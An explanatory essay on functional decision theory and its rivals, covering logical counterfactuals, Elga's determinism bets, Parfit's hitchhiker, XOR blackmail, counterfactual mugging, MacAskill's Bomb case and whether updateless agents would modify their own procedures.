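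Schwarz adds that the agent's probabilities would no longer obey the rules of probability. While supposing the false output, she would presumably still be certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, but she would reject one of their consequences, that the supposition is false. This undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem of Joyce's, which derives expected-utility reasoning from constraints on preferences and beliefs, carries over to FDT, because the theorem assumes probabilities that obey these rules.

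It is also unclear whether an agent who supposes that FDT returns something different in one problem should hold fixed what it returns in others. If she doesn't, FDT could recommend an act in the first problem because of the benefits of doing something else in another.

MacAskill tries to imagine the closest possible world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. He finds that its physics would also have to be radically different, because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, and that it would have no atoms or electrons and nothing of value. An FDT agent who compared outputs by imagining such worlds would be comparing the actual world with worthless ones.

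Some critics conclude that FDT gives no verdict even in Newcomb's problem. The predictor will rarely run an exact copy of the agent. Suppose it runs a different program that reliably agrees with hers, and her procedure in fact returns "one box". FDT's verdict then depends on what the predictor's program would return in the impossible case where her procedure returned "two boxes". These critics think there is no such fact, and therefore that FDT gives advice only when the predictor's simulation is exact. MacAskill similarly calls FDT "a promissory note" until somebody explains its conditionals.

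To avoid the impossibility, Barnett suggests that the agent hold fixed that her twin uses the same decision function as she does, *whichever function that is*, and suppose that they both use a different one. This supposition is possible, and because it changes both players together, it avoids the problem with imagining a different procedure in her own head alone. But the agent still needs a criterion for which other agents share her function.

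A defender of FDT can also point out that Yudkowsky and Soares's formula blocks Barnett's argument by cutting the output off from its causes, but this works only if the graph contains the right arrows.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. An agent only has to reason about questions such as how a prediction would change if her procedure returned something else, not about every false mathematical statement, and people handle such questions fairly well. Still, they call the lack of a satisfactory account of this reasoning the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT, and they don't know whether Pearl's framework can provide one. Soares and Levinstein concede that FDT also needs an account of when two different algorithms are similar enough to vary together. They think their own examples are clear without one, because any acceptable theory will have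 exact copies return the same output. This reasoning applies to twins but not to a predictor that only approximates the agent.

### Reasoning before the answer is known

One reply is that a false supposition causes trouble only for an agent that can already refute it. The player in the red room couldn't refute the false one, so she could reason from both outputs without knowing which was false.

People reason this way about ordinary mathematics. Suppose someone wants to know whether a large number is prime and initially thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. She uses a random test that every prime passes and that a non-prime passes at most a quarter of the time. If the number passes five independent rounds, the probability that it is prime is at least 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. To calculate this, she had to consider how likely the results would be if the number were not prime.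 Her reasoning is sound even if the number is prime and the case she considered is therefore impossible.

Schwarz anticipates part of this reply, saying that the difference between mathematical truth and provability won't help. He is right about an agent that can find every proof. A limited agent can restrict herself to what she has derived so far, though her conclusions may then change as she keeps thinking. The reply also supports conditioning better than intervening. The person testing the number conditions on a supposition about it, and the player in the red room adds a supposition and draws conclusions from it, but neither cuts any arrows in a graph. An agent that must ignore whatever led to her output, as FDT requires, still needs to know which facts led to it.

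### Does causation have better foundations?

Defenders of FDT also argue that CDT has similar gaps. Pearl's method defines an intervention using a causal graph, so it already assumes causation. Lewis's approach depends on what happens in the closest possible world where the agent acts differently, but it is not always obvious which world is closest. Barnett, who rejects FDT, accepts part of the comparison. Barnett grants that philosophers have no precise analysis of causal dependence, but says that people can usually recognise it and that the missing analysis is not a fatal flaw in CDT. Experiments, however, can at least test many causal claims.

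Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that CDT also requires the agent to imagine impossibilities, because she must suppose that her physical act changes while the output of her decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies this. He says that when we ask what would happen if she took one box, we also imagine that her decision function returns "one box". He adds that Lewis's, Joyce's and Skyrms's versions of CDT never require her to suppose an impossible proposition. On these versions, for example, she might imagine having had a slightly different brain, which is possible.

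This defense of CDT is harder to make in a deterministic world. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a deterministic agent can perform only one act, just as her function can return only one output. They conclude that any principled objection to saying she controls her function's output applies equally to saying she controls her act.

### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga turned this worry about determinism into a proof, which Fusco sets out before replying to it. An agent is highly confident in D, a deterministic theory of the laws of nature. Let H be the claim that the past was such that, according to D, she will raise her hand. Elga considers two bets:

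| | Raise hand | Keep hand down |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the laws | Wins a prize if D is true | Wins the same prize if D is false |
| Bet on the past | $1,000,000 if H is true | $1,000,000 if H is true, plus $1,000 |

In the bet on the laws, it seems she should raise her hand, because she is confident that D is true. The bet on the past has the structure of Newcomb's problem. She can't affect the past, so under CDT she should keep her hand down and collect the extra $1,000. Elga proves that she cannot justify both choices with the same probabilities unless she gives some probability to a self-contradictory scenario.

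Suppose she raises her hand. If D is true, the past must have led to this, so H is true as well. H is therefore at least as probable as D. Now suppose she keeps her hand down. If H is true, D wrongly implied that she would raise it, so D is false. "Not D" is therefore at least as probable as H. And if raising her hand is the better choice in the bet on the laws, D must be more probable on the supposition that she raises it than "not D" is on the supposition that she doesn't. Putting these together:

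P(H if raised) ≥ P(D if raised) > P(not D if down) ≥ P(H if down)

So H is more probable if she raises her hand. If the two middle probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the difference is at least 0.8, which is worth $800,000 in the bet on the past. She should then raise her hand in that bet too, contrary to CDT. She could avoid this conclusion by holding both the past and the laws fixed while she varies her act. But she would then give some probability to a scenario as impossible as any that FDT requires her to suppose: D is true, the past and D together guarantee one act, and she performs the other.

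### Fusco's answer

Fusco replies that a follower of CDT can start both bets with the same probabilities but have different ones by the time she acts. As in Death in Damascus, what she expects to do affects what she believes about the prediction. In these bets, D serves as the predictor.

Fusco illustrates this with someone in Hoboken who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left her $10 in Hoboken if it expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it expected her to go. Suppose she starts out 75% sure that she will stay and that the predictor expected this. Staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50, and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. On Skyrms's model of deliberation, she grows more confident that she will stay, which makes staying look even better, so she stays.

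In another problem, a different predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it expected her to stay, and $5 is waiting for her in Secaucus either way. Going pays $5 more whatever the prediction was, so she grows confident that she will go. She starts both problems with the same probabilities but ends with different ones.

In the same way, an agent in the bet on the laws can become confident that she will raise her hand, and therefore that H is true. In the bet on the past, she becomes confident that she will keep it down, and therefore that H is false. Elga's proof shows that no single set of final probabilities supports both choices, but CDT doesn't require her to use the same set in both bets.

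Someone might object that she could face both bets at once, but she can have only one set of probabilities. Fusco answers that the combined prizes create a new problem. If the Hoboken predictors both expected her to stay, staying is worth $30 and going $25. If they both expected her to go, staying is worth nothing and going $20. Going is now better only if they expected her to go, so CDT isn't committed to it. Likewise, if the prize for betting correctly on the laws is more than $1,000, Elga's combined bet no longer has the structure of Newcomb's problem.

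Fusco's own version of CDT is more permissive than Skyrms's because it allows any ratifiable act, whatever probabilities the agent started with. The agent may therefore go to Secaucus for the $15, but she doesn't have to. In the bet on the laws, this version *allows* her to raise her hand, which is weaker than Elga's intuition that raising it is the right choice.

Fusco also discusses a question from the philosopher Cian Dorr. In a deterministic world, if someone who didn't blink a moment ago had blinked, would the past or the laws of nature have been different? Both answers seem strange. Fusco argues that an agent can use CDT without choosing between them. Even an agent who is certain that a predictor used the true deterministic laws can choose between Hoboken and Secaucus by the method just described.

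This gives CDT some advantage over FDT. In these cases, a follower of CDT needs to know only that the prediction doesn't depend on her act, and can leave open what else would have been different if she had acted otherwise. A follower of FDT claims that the prediction depends on her output, and she has to explain why it does when the predictor isn't running an exact copy of her procedure.

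## Should the agent hold its observations fixed when it compares outputs?

An observation is an input to the agent's procedure, but it can also be a consequence of the procedure's output. This happens when a predictor has already worked out the output and used it to decide what the agent will see. The agent must then decide whether to take the observation as given even when it considers an output that would probably have prevented that observation.

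The usual example is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city, provided that she pays on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the promise but is very good at detecting lies. The post *Operationalizing FDT* (2026) values the rescue at 1,000 and the payment at −1. Ignoring the driver's rare mistakes, the two options are worth:

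| | Judged before the driver decides | Judged in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 999 | 999 |
| Refuse | 0 | 1,000 |

Before the driver decides, paying is better by 999. Once the agent is in the city, refusing is better by 1.

EDT updates on the observation before comparing acts. Once the agent is in the city, she is safe whatever she does next, so EDT recommends refusing to pay, as does CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if she can foresee this, she cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves her in the desert. UDT evaluates each output using the probabilities she had before the observation, so it recommends paying. FDT also recommends paying, because its formula uses the observation only to pick which output to set. Even if the driver predicts correctly only 99% of the time, paying is worth 0.99 × 999 ≈ 989 in advance, and refusing is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.

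### Transparent boxes

Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent works the same way. Suppose the agent sees $1,000,000 in the second box, which the predictor puts there only if it expects her to respond by taking that box alone. Taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 and taking only the second gets her $1,000,000, so EDT recommends taking both, although it recommends taking only the second when that box is opaque.

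The comparison changes if the agent evaluates her policies before she sees the boxes. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent takes the $1,000 whenever the second box is empty. A policy of leaving the $1,000 when she sees the million has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, while a policy of always taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

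Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that these people are reacting to how the stories are told, since refusing to pay the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. They also argue that followers of CDT and EDT would both bind themselves in advance to leave the $1,000, and that an agent who predictably acts as if bound gets the same benefit without having to bind itself.

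They also argue from the value of information. Economists usually hold that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. But an EDT agent would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold here if the predictor takes the blindfold into account, because she would then face the ordinary Newcomb's problem and expect $990,000 instead of $11,000. A defender of EDT can reply that the usual argument for the value of information assumes that what the agent sees doesn't depend on how she would react to it. That assumption fails here, so paying for the blindfold is less embarrassing for EDT than it sounds. It is still a large expense that an updateless agent avoids, because she doesn't need the blindfold.

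### XOR blackmail

In these two cases, updating on the observation makes the agent refuse to give something up, but it can also make her pay for nothing. Soares and Levinstein describe a case with the same structure as Fallenstein's email about a scandal. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 exactly when either she has termites and will not pay, or she has no termites and will pay. The case is called "XOR blackmail" because XOR is the logical term for "one or the other but not both".

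Suppose the probability of termites is 1% and the predictor makes no mistakes.

| Policy on receiving the letter | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Once the letter arrives, paying implies that she has no termites and loses $1,000, while refusing implies that she loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying, although a policy of paying costs $990 more on average and saves no houses, since it only changes which households receive letters.

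The agent goes wrong only when she both updates on the letter and conditions on her output, because she then holds the letter fixed while letting the probability of termites vary with her output. If she conditions on her output without updating on the letter, the probability of termites is 1% whether or not she pays, so she refuses. If she updates on the letter and then intervenes on her act, as CDT requires, she also refuses, because paying doesn't change whether she has termites.

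The order of the steps matters too, as it did for the prisoner who saw a red light. If she first intervenes on her output and then updates on the letter, she pays, because if her procedure returns "pay", a letter can arrive only if there are no termites.

Either repair leads the agent to refuse the blackmailer, but they give different results for the hitchhiker. If she updates on her observation and then intervenes on her act, she is left in the desert. If she leaves the observation out and otherwise conditions as EDT does, she pays the driver. This second approach is updateless EDT, and some critics think FDT reduces to it. It gets both cases right without any account of how an abstract output affects the world, and I think these cases support it at least as well as they support FDT. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (Elias Schmied, 2026) also treats whether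 to update as a separate question from the choice between EDT and CDT.

### What a logical intervention should forget

FDT can reach the same answers, but only if its intervention works in a particular way. In ordinary CDT, the effects of the act an agent is considering lie in the future, so she can't have observed them yet, and it makes no difference whether an intervention keeps or discards what she knows about facts downstream of her act. But she may already have observed effects of her decision procedure's abstract output. For example, the hitchhiker can see that she is in the city, and her being there is downstream of her procedure's output.

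*Operationalizing FDT* therefore distinguishes two definitions. On one, the agent cuts the output's links to its causes and then supposes an output, keeping everything she has observed. On the other, she also forgets the values of all facts downstream of the output before she makes the supposition. Only the second definition leads her to pay the driver. She could also forget the downstream facts *without* cutting the links, which gives an evidential variant. The letter is downstream of the output as well, so the definitions imply these verdicts:

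| | Pays the driver? | Pays the blackmailer? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep observations, cut links | No | Yes |
| Keep observations, do not cut links (EDT) | No | Yes |
| Forget downstream facts, cut links | Yes | No |
| Forget downstream facts, do not cut links | Yes | No |

In these two cases, only forgetting, not cutting, changes what the agent does. The post separates the last two rows with a "logical" version of XOR blackmail. Early in her life, an agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money has no influence on whether she dies, and there is no letter to forget. If she conditions on burning it, she expects to live, so the evidential variant burns it. If she cuts the links, she keeps her $10.

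The post doesn't settle which variant is better, partly because it is hard to see how the case could arise. In ordinary XOR blackmail, the agent learns the "one or the other" fact from a trustworthy letter. An agent who doesn't update on letters would have to deduce that fact, and it is unclear how she could unless burning the money did affect her survival.

Both variants also require a way to tell which facts are downstream. The post proposes inferring this from patterns of independence, as with ordinary causal graphs. But those patterns disappear once the agent knows the facts, so she would have to recover her earlier uncertainty, perhaps from the prices a logical inductor gave on an earlier day. Another proposal counts two facts as related when their shortest proofs share structure, which would work even for facts she already knows. However, it is less clear how this would show which of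 two related facts is downstream of the other.

### Forgetting more than the consequences

Sometimes an agent would have wanted in advance to set aside an observation, even though her output did nothing to produce it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) discuss such a case, counterfactual mugging, in *Understanding Trust*. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives her $100 if she would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, but once she learns that the coin landed heads, paying loses her $10 and gains her nothing.

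The coin doesn't depend on her output, so if she forgets only the facts that do, she still knows it landed heads and refuses to pay. Under UDT she also disregards the coin's result, so she pays. *Operationalizing FDT* adds a rule against updating on any observation, for a reason unrelated to predictors.

An agent who updates on her observations and also counts the payoff from every copy of her choice can count the same fact twice. Suppose a researcher tosses a fair coin and wakes a sleeper once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory between wakings. Each time she wakes, she may bet on tails, risking $3 to win $1. If she always accepts, she wins $2 in total after tails and loses $3 after heads, an average loss of 50 cents. On one common view, waking up should raise her probability of tails to 2/3. If she then also counts both winning bets, she calculates an average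 gain of about 33 cents (2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3) and accepts.

Not updating may seem to mean ignoring what one has learned. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines someone who thought she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus but learned, after tasting both, that she prefers hummus. Judged by her earlier probabilities, she should apparently choose avocado, which is absurd. Demski replies in the comments that a policy can give different outputs for the inputs "liking hummus" and "liking avocado". Even by her earlier probabilities, the best policy is to eat whichever she turns out to like.

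An updateless agent can therefore act exactly as if it had updated. Demski and colleagues show when it should, using a counterfactual mugging with a coin of unknown bias. The agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what she would do after the tosses she actually saw, she should estimate the bias from them and pay when the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor rewards her according to how often she would pay across all possible practice results, she should treat the coin as fair whatever she saw. In general, she can update on a piece of evidence if what she does after seeing it doesn't affect how likely she was to see it or what happens in cases where she sees something else. The hitchhiker's arrival in the city fails the first condition, because whether she would pay affects whether she gets there.

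### Doubting the observation

An agent could also keep updating on her observations but assume less about where she is. Suppose the predictor in the transparent Newcomb's problem is perfect and works by simulating her. *CDT=EDT=UDT* points out that if she accepts that she really faces a full box, she must be certain that she will leave the $1,000, even if her procedure returns "both boxes", so she cannot condition on taking both. The post attributes this problem to the rule that an agent becomes certain of whatever she observes. The full box she sees might exist only in the predictor's simulation.

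*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) develops this idea for CDT. Suppose the agent in the ordinary Newcomb's problem thinks she is equally likely to be the real player or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box *causes* the predictor to fill the opaque box. CDT therefore favours one-boxing by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

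They ask how far this extends when predictors don't run simulations. If the probability of each prediction varies smoothly with the agent's probability of making the predicted choice, they can assign her beliefs about where she is that make CDT permit the best policy, as judged in advance by conditioning. If the probability of a prediction jumps instead, in some cases no reasonable beliefs of this kind have that result.

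CDT can also permit a policy without requiring it. *Operationalizing FDT* describes three deterministic copies of an agent who can each press a button. She gets $1,000 if at least two copies press, and loses $1 for each copy that presses. If all three press, she nets $997. But a CDT agent who expects both of the other copies to press, or neither, concludes that pressing would lose her $1 and gain her nothing. If the copies can randomise, the best policy is to press with a probability of about 0.9995. CDT then permits that policy, but it also permits never pressing.

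### The argument from payoffs

Yudkowsky and Soares defend leaving the $1,000 mainly by pointing to results. A capable predictor will nearly always show followers of CDT and EDT an empty box, and followers of FDT a full one. They add that everyone would be glad to hear that their beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be odd if they had to hide the correct theory of rationality from her for her own good.

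In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says that an agent who sees what is in both boxes should take both, because she is guaranteed $1,000 more than if she took one. He grants that people who irrationally take one box usually leave much richer. Defenders of CDT give the same reply in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, but it is stronger here because EDT also recommends taking both.

MacAskill objects that the argument confuses the question of which procedure it would be best to run with the question of which act is right. The best procedure depends on the world. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, agents would do better following any other theory. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases by considering only "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour and not on how she arrives at it. MacAskill complains that they don't define this class precisely.

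Demski answers that the claim has a clear meaning for UDT, namely that UDT gets the highest expected value by its own initial probabilities. In a game with one player and a fully specified structure, nobody has to define fairness separately, because the game cannot represent a reward for thinking in a certain way. The argument is precise, but it depends heavily on using the initial probabilities as the standard. An agent who values her acts by her present probabilities can accept every calculation and still deny that she should act on her initial probabilities.

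### Bomb

In MacAskill's main counterexample, this would severely harm the agent. She must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor simulated her and put a bomb in Left only if it expected her to take Right. Its error rate was one in a trillion trillion, and it wrote in a note that it expected her to take Right. The predictor is long dead, and she is the last person in the universe and will never meet another one.

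According to FDT, she should take Left. If her procedure returned "Left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this and left the box empty, so she would save $100. Under CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100 and live. MacAskill proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would lead to should take the act with the best result. He thinks any plausible theory must satisfy it.

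MacAskill's description of the case leaves open whether the simulation also saw a bomb, a question one commenter raises. If it didn't, the predictor tested the agent's output on a different input. A real bomb then shows that the predictor has made a mistake, and UDT allows the agent to take Right. Schmied removes the ambiguity by having the predictor ask what the agent would do if she saw exactly this bomb.

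If the simulation did see a bomb, she can't tell whether she is the simulation, so she could be the one whose choice keeps the bomb out of the box. The same commenter notes that this justifies taking Left only if she cares about the real person when she is the simulation. If she cares only about herself, she should take Right, because that saves her life if she is the real person, and she gains nothing from either choice if she is a simulation about to end. UDT assigns value to whole histories of the world, so it can't represent this kind of selfishness. Another commenter adds that even a selfish agent would have committed herself to Left before opening her eyes.

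Defenders of Left compare the policies in advance. A policy of taking Left has a one in a trillion trillion chance of killing the agent, while a policy of taking Right almost always costs $100. Left is therefore the better policy unless death is worse than losing $100 trillion trillion. People accept far greater risks to save far less whenever they cross a road to a cheaper shop. Demski compares an agent who now objects to Left with a gambler who took a bet at those odds, lost, and complains that the bet was irrational.

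The comparison leaves out that the agent in front of the boxes can still save her life for $100, while the gambler has nothing left to decide. Demski also argues that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and that one should evaluate an agent over everything that account makes possible. That is a reasonable way to test a design, but it is less clear why the agent herself, who knows which possibility is real, must adopt the tester's point of view.

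Bomb and the hitchhiker problem have the same formal structure, but the observation relates differently to the agent's policy in each. An agent who would pay the driver nearly always reaches the city, so when she pays, she is following the policy that got her rescued. An agent who would take Left almost never sees a bomb there, so if she does see one, her policy has already failed to prevent it. This may be why paying the driver seems sensible and burning to death does not. But neither side can use this difference to treat the two cases differently. Someone who compares policies in advance should pay the driver and take Left, while someone who holds the observation fixed should refuse to pay and take Right.

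MacAskill proposes evaluating acts and dispositions separately, using CDT for both. It can then be right to become someone who pays drivers, and still wrong to pay once in the city. In Schmied's related compromise, taking Right is the rational act, but the agent should make a general commitment now to do whatever she would have wanted to commit to, and then keep it out of loyalty to her past self. Schmied thinks MacAskill's version fails in a counterfactual mugging where the coin's result was never in doubt, because the world in which the agent collects the $100 was never possible. Both proposals recover much of what FDT recommends, but they require the agent to act, at the critical moment, against what she then judges to be rational.

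### Agents that keep their own procedure

Defenders of updatelessness regard that as a defect because they think a good theory should not recommend its own replacement. Yudkowsky and Soares note that, under CDT, an agent should change how it will decide in future problems with predictors but keep taking both boxes in any that have already begun. Some causal decision theorists accept this inconsistency as rational.

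Demski and colleagues prove that, under a fairness assumption, an updateless agent has no reason to replace its procedure. They define UDT by conditioning on the policy, using the agent's initial probabilities. Some of the agent's available acts may rewrite its own future outputs, but for any policy that includes such acts, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without rewriting anything. They assume fairness, meaning that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. The agent therefore never *strictly* prefers a self-modifying policy, although it may be indifferent.

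We can learn little about trust from this result, because the agent chooses its whole policy in one calculation and never has to rely on a later decision. A more realistic agent works out each output when it needs it, and values that output using the probabilities it started with. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) uses a similar standard in game theory. If a player changes what they do at one decision point, and does so every time the player reaches that point, the paper values the change by the player's expected utility before the game begins.

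An agent that chooses one output at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a button twice, with no memory of the first press but knowing which press it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red the other time, it expects more money from pressing red this time. It would then gain by rewriting itself to choose a policy covering both presses. A second theorem therefore assumes that the agent faces no such traps. Demski and colleagues find this assumption unsatisfying because it nearly assumes that the agent's decisions are good.

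In Demski and colleagues' main theorem, the agent knows that its later choices will follow the same decision rule, but not what those choices will be. Under several further assumptions, it still doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself. Each modification may change only one output, and choosing outputs separately must lead to the same choices as choosing them jointly. The agent must also value a choice it hasn't yet made at least as highly as it would if it already knew the best option. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

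These theorems show that an agent can judge success by its initial probabilities without wanting to abandon that standard, which an agent following CDT cannot do with its own standard in Newcomb's problem. They don't show that taking Left is rational, because they rely on that standard themselves and assume the fairness that MacAskill questions.

The initial probabilities are a further difficulty for agents that have to work things out. A logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, so a policy that looks best by those prices may be terrible. Demski and colleagues want a version of UDT that acts as though it had updated on its later calculations whenever that helps. They have not yet found one, partly because it is unclear what should count as an observation when an agent learns something just by thinking.
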